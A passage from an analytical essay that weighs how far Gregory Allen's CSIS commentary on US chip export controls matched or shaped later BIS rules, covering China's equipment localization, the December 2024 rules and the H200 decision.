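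Some of Allen's colleagues took a similar view. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell called the controls a short-term palliative and wrote that they reduced the revenue that pays for research. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (September 2026), Wessner argued that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants targeted restrictions combined with sustained investment in American innovation.

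Allen's main reply is that China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment before the controls. It had set targets for doing so in 2015. The effort became a national security priority in April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips and nearly bankrupted it. In 2019, YMTC began a campaign to remove American suppliers, with more than 800 people working on it full time. Allen told The Wire China that these were YMTC employees, but he wrote a year later, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), that the number included suppliers' staff.

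The YMTC example supports the critics' claim that controls made China keener to replace American technology, and Allen accepts that claim. No significant US controls applied to YMTC in 2019, but Allen says it acted out of fear of future ones, and Washington's treatment of other Chinese companies had given it good reason to fear them. His stronger argument is that most of this damage had already happened by 2022, so further controls would add little to China's motivation but could make its task much harder. He also noted that China had come to dominate solar cells without any American export controls to provoke it.

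Allen cited figures showing that the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales in China faster than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the last year is an estimate). The controls had not eliminated their Chinese revenue. But this is also evidence of the leak Allen complained about, since the sales that funded American research were equipping Chinese factories. The stricter controls he wanted would cost the companies some of that revenue. He expected them to recover much of it elsewhere, because the world would still need the chips and other countries would buy the machines to make them.

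Allen acknowledged that the controls had another drawback, because the three companies were supplying more of their Chinese customers from factories outside the United States. In 2016, the companies' equipment sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of all such exports to China from the United States. By 2024, the ratio was 3.1. Allen's sources attributed much of the shift to companies legally avoiding controls that applied only to exports from the United States.

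### What Chinese companies were making by 2026

Newer figures strengthen the critics' case on equipment. Allen's 2024 paper put Chinese suppliers' share of their home market at 9.6 percent in 2023, or 15 percent by another estimate. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell reported in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) that the share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. The critics plausibly argue that the danger of losing foreign supplies gave Chinese companies their own reason to switch. Beijing had pressed them to buy domestic products for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were better. Allen's evidence that the government was already determined in 2018 does not rebut this explanation. However, most of the new sales were probably of equipment for older kinds of chips.

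Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, by one estimate that Allen cited. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have half the market in 2026. The projected shift is partly a result of government policy, since Washington banned Nvidia's best chips and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the ones Washington still allowed.

Huawei's use of TSMC shows that SMIC's capacity to make AI chips was still limited. Shivakumar and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million pieces of silicon for its Ascend AI processors. This was enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs, which use two pieces each. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the deception. Huawei would have had little reason to take that risk if SMIC could have made anything like 10 million AI chips a year. By March 2026, Alibaba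 had reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, which it compared to Nvidia's H20. Chinese companies had earlier ordered about 1.3 million H20s.

Wessner (2026) told Congress in April that Chinese companies could make chips "close to the leading edge". But three weeks earlier, he, Shivakumar and Howell had published a paper concluding that the controls had effectively kept China from going beyond 7 nanometres, a generation that TSMC was mass-producing in 2018.

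This pattern supports Allen's central argument better than his production estimate does. SMIC reached 7 nanometres with the immersion machines that ASML was allowed to sell it, and has struggled to go further without EUV machines, which ASML was barred from selling it. Chinese scientists have now reportedly built an EUV machine, which Allen had thought might take a decade or more. It would still have to work reliably enough for mass production. Its builders reportedly used parts from old ASML machines, bought second-hand.

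## How far CSIS commentary shaped later controls

Several measures that Allen called for in 2023 later appeared in American rules, but that does not show that BIS adopted them because of him. Influence can mean that other people use an analyst's work, as shown by reprints, press quotations and invitations to testify. It can also mean that a later rule contains what the analyst recommended, which anyone can check by comparing the two texts. Good evidence for the strongest claim, that the recommendation caused the rule, would be an official's account, a draft that changed after the paper came out, or a proposal so unusual that officials probably got it from nowhere else.

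Many people used Allen's work, and some of his proposals match later rules. There is no good evidence that he caused any of them.

### Who used the work

Specialists used CSIS's material within days of the October 2023 update. On 20 October, *New Export Controls!* (Pagoda Capital News, 2023), a podcast transcript on the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, included a graphic on the new chip rules credited to Allen. Four days later, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) used CSIS's chart of the thresholds to explain the new test in *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. Reprinting the chart did not commit them to Allen's opinions.

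The Wire China introduced Allen as one of Washington's most influential analysts of the chip controls. The interviewer, Eliot Chen, a former CSIS researcher, gave no example of a rule that Allen had changed. Journalists often quoted Allen, and he testified before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. It is less clear how far Congress has relied on his work beyond inviting him to speak.

Allen talked to government officials, and in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* (December 2024) he cited unnamed ones on where BIS had meant to set particular thresholds. He had also worked at the Pentagon, which takes part in the government's debates over these rules. These contacts gave him a chance to influence policy, but they also make it harder to interpret a match between his proposals and later rules, because an analyst who talks to officials may recommend what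 they already plan to do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the main changes of December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). When BIS explained the new controls on foreign-made equipment and the new warning signs for exporters, it referred to public comments, supply-chain data and open-source information, but named no think tank. This is only weak evidence against Allen's influence, since officials can use an idea without naming its author.

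### Too late for the October 2023 update

Allen made his main proposals of 2023 in his CSIS report on Huawei. The latest event he mentions in it took place on 18 September, and he describes updated controls as still to come, so the report appeared at most about four weeks before the update of 17 October. BIS gave its chip rule the docket number 231013-0248, which suggests that the text was ready by 13 October.

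BIS had been working towards the update for much longer. It asked for public comments when it issued the first controls in October 2022, and officials had reportedly recognised the problem with the A800 and H800 by that December. Patel and colleagues called the bans on those chips "long-rumored". They also noted that parts of the new equipment rule repeated translations of Japan's rules word for word, so those parts fairly clearly came from Japan's rules.

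Allen's October 2022 paper is a better candidate for influence because it came out a year before the update. In it he pointed out that no American control depended on who owned a company, and in October 2023 BIS introduced one based on where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. But Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, also saw this gap, calling it an "obvious loophole" in the Pagoda Capital News transcript.

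### Allen's proposals and the December 2024 rules

The rules of 2 December 2024 are a fairer test of CSIS's influence, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had more than a year to consider the Huawei report. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, on three types of software and on high-bandwidth memory. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

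It also extended the foreign direct product rule. US law can now cover a machine built abroad if it contains a chip made with American equipment. American tools are so common in chip factories that BIS tells exporters to treat any chip in a listed machine as a sign that the rule may apply. Thirty-three countries are exempt, including Japan and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A Dutch company that ships a restricted machine to China from Malaysia therefore needs an American licence.

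| What Allen wanted in 2023 | What BIS did in December 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Stop American and allied companies from helping China's makers of equipment and components | Put many Chinese equipment makers on the Entity List and clarified the American control on components | Partial |
| Crack down on sales of spare parts through third parties | Gave exporters eight more warning signs to check | Partial |
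| Stop allied companies from avoiding controls through foreign subsidiaries | Extended US law to many machines made abroad | Close, but through American law |
| Bring South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole EU into the controls | Applied US law to South Korean equipment and exempted most EU countries | Partial |
| Restrict many products for all of China at once, without warning | Aimed many of the controls at particular companies, after months of press reports | Little |

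Allen said governments should take the measures in every row but the last. He did not firmly recommend that one, but thought the case for it would be stronger if SMIC had been deceiving its suppliers.

The match on equipment makers is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because BIS had already restricted American supplies to these companies in October 2022 and was extending its own policy in 2024. Allen's contribution was to argue that allied companies should stop supplying them too. More than a year later, he wrote that allied governments still had no comparable controls on components. The new Entity List entries partly made up for this by showing allied officials which Chinese companies worried Washington.

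BIS did less on spare parts than Allen wanted. One of the new warning signs is an order for chipmaking equipment from a distributor that has no factory, but it applies to items that the supplier would ordinarily install or customise for the user. That description fits large machines better than spare parts. Other warning signs could catch some parts, such as when a new customer orders something designed for a company now on the Entity List. All the warning signs rely on exporters to investigate their own customers.

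The later controls match Allen's commentary most closely on equipment made abroad. Besides the problem of Japanese and Dutch subsidiaries, his Huawei report had pointed out that machines made by American companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia often fell outside the rules. BIS gave a similar reason for its new rule, writing that Chinese companies had continued to buy equipment made outside the United States with American technology. BIS presented this as its own finding, and it had access to licence applications and supply-chain data that Allen did not.

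Allen's 2023 proposals did not include one of the most important later controls, the restrictions on selling high-bandwidth memory to China. Without this memory, AI processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that it accounts for about half the cost of making an Nvidia AI chip. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it in large quantities. BIS banned sales to China of memory stacks that transfer more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This allows a type introduced in 2016, subject to restrictions on the buyer, and blocks everything newer.

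Here SemiAnalysis has a better claim to have anticipated BIS. In October 2023, Patel and colleagues listed technologies "still left wide open", including memory manufacturing and the machines that make vertical connections through stacked chips. High-bandwidth memory requires these connections. In December 2024, BIS restricted some of these machines and rewrote its definition of advanced memory to cover stacked chips. When several analysts publish lists of gaps, a later rule can easily match one of them, so this match does not prove that SemiAnalysis caused the change either.

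### Allen's verdict on the December 2024 rules

Allen discussed the rules with Patel on ChinaTalk the day they came out. The episode summary called the guests "unimpressed" and compared the new controls to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which it said was exactly what China wanted. The summary does not separate Allen's views from Patel's, but Allen published his own assessment nine days later.

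In that CSIS paper, Allen wrote that the rules fitted the 2022 strategy and tightened it in most respects. His main complaint was the delay. Reuters had reported in late July 2024 that controls on high-bandwidth memory were likely, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August. In February, the memory maker CXMT had reportedly begun buying equipment to make its own. Allen argued that Washington could update its controls only once a year, while Chinese companies made expensive decisions at short notice. He wanted simpler rules, issued faster and revised more often.

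"Once a year" was a little unfair, since BIS had revised the rules in April 2024, though mostly to correct and clarify them. BIS then moved faster. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* counts four major rules between 2 December 2024 and the second week of January 2025.

Allen's demand for speed also conflicts with his demand for allied support. He had told The Wire China that the controls would have to be multilateral to work, and persuading other governments takes time. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she worked with allies because she had to make sure that China could not simply buy the same equipment from Japan, South Korea or Europe. Allen answered that waiting is itself a policy decision, and not always the right one. That is true, but it leaves open how long officials should wait for Japan.

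Allen also objected that BIS had left CXMT off the Entity List, even though it was one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to advanced high-bandwidth memory. CXMT's capacity had reportedly grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, which made it a very large customer for foreign equipment. Allen concluded that the equipment industry had found these sales too attractive to give up. He also cited an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government had argued against listing the company.

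The other Chinese company was XMC, a subsidiary of the flash memory maker YMTC. BIS put it on the Entity List because of a significant risk that it would help to make advanced chips, but an exemption let it keep buying equipment for older ones. Sellers must notify BIS 45 days before each shipment and confirm every year that XMC is not using the equipment for advanced chips. Allen thought the rule came too late, and that XMC could still buy machines for permitted work and later use them to make memory for AI, much as he suspected SMIC of doing.

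Allen had already complained in 2023 that Washington gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. BIS may have been listening to him, but it did not follow his advice on this point, which he pressed hardest.

### Other influences on BIS

BIS credits outsiders with some changes. Commenters on the October 2023 rules asked it to name the factories that made advanced chips and the companies working to replace foreign equipment. BIS supported the idea and linked its December 2024 additions to the Entity List to these requests. It also attributed a later rule on checks by chip factories to "requests from the public". These cases of influence are better documented than any involving Allen, though the commenters asked for clearer rules, not necessarily stricter ones.

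Equipment makers could also influence the controls by asking BIS for advisory opinions, which are usually private and cover matters such as whether a particular factory makes advanced chips. Allen's industry sources told him that these opinions had allowed many more sales to China. Other departments debate the published rules, but BIS generally writes the opinions alone, and Allen's government sources described it as more receptive to exporters than the rest of the government. If his sources were right, exporters could change what reached China without any change in the published rules.

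Some pressure for tighter controls came from Congress. After Huawei launched its phone, a group of members wrote to the Commerce Department alleging that SMIC had broken US law by making the chip. They raised the point before Allen, who cited their letter in his Huawei report and thought they seemed to be right. In October 2025, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that ASML had sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024 and that BIS had granted licences to supply SMIC even after listing it. Allen had criticised the same licences two years earlier, but the committee based its findings on its own investigation.

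The simplest explanation for the Biden years is that Allen and the officials had broadly the same goals and saw the same gaps in the controls. His papers may have helped some of them argue for tighter rules inside the government, but outsiders can't tell how much without the officials' testimony or records.

### The H200 decision

Under President Donald Trump, Allen's advice differed from what the government wanted. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its TPP is also far above the October 2023 limit. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

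Allen had not expected Trump to relax the chip controls. When The Wire China asked him in late 2023 whether the controls could succeed under a second Trump administration, he said he did not expect a Republican administration to "walk back this agreement" because few Republican leaders wanted looser controls on technology for China. He may have meant the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment, in which case the H200 decision did not directly contradict him. But his reasoning applied to technology exports in general, and his forecast was wrong about chips. He may have been right about most Republican leaders, but Trump could relax the controls without their support. The Trump administration did later tighten the rules on renting chips abroad.

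Six days before the announcement, Allen defended the controls in the Senate. In his written testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), he said the most strategically significant American move in the AI race was denying China advanced chips and the means to make them. He thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the chip ban China would have built the first data centre with a million AI chips. He also conceded that the government had implemented the strategy badly.

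To show how much the controls hurt, Allen cited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen attributed this to using H800s instead of H100s. In his Huawei report he had put the penalty at 10 to 30 percent, and he did not explain the difference. If the higher figure were right, the 2022 rule would have worked much better than he had said.

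Allen spent much of his testimony answering the argument that sales to China pay for American research and discourage Chinese competitors. He asked the senators to imagine the United States selling China nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and go on supporting its own shipyards, so the sales would not preserve the American lead. He admitted the example was extreme. It shows that export revenue does not always protect a lead, but it fits chipmaking machines better than chips, because a Chinese company that takes apart an H200 still needs a factory that can make one.

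Allen's evidence from other industries is more useful. He added electric cars to his earlier example of solar cells, and China grew strong in both industries without American export controls. Allen also cited a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, which compared China's progress in different parts of the chip industry with its 2015 targets. Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips but perhaps to miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concluded that technical difficulty and market conditions predicted China's progress better than export controls did. His conclusion weakens the claim that controls generally speed China up, but it also makes it harder to credit them with slowing China down. He also warned against judging controls from a few examples.

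The testimony never mentioned the H200, and it came too close to the announcement to be a fair test of whether Allen could change the president's mind. But he had publicly argued against selling better chips to China since at least July, when he objected to the H20 decision, and the administration went ahead anyway. His arguments were not enough to stop a president who wanted the sales, although they may have had more influence on Biden's officials, who already agreed with much of what he said.

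Beijing then blocked imports of the H200. Allen discussed that decision and the new BIS policy on his podcast, in *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*. The block fits what he had told the Senate, that no American policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American chips.
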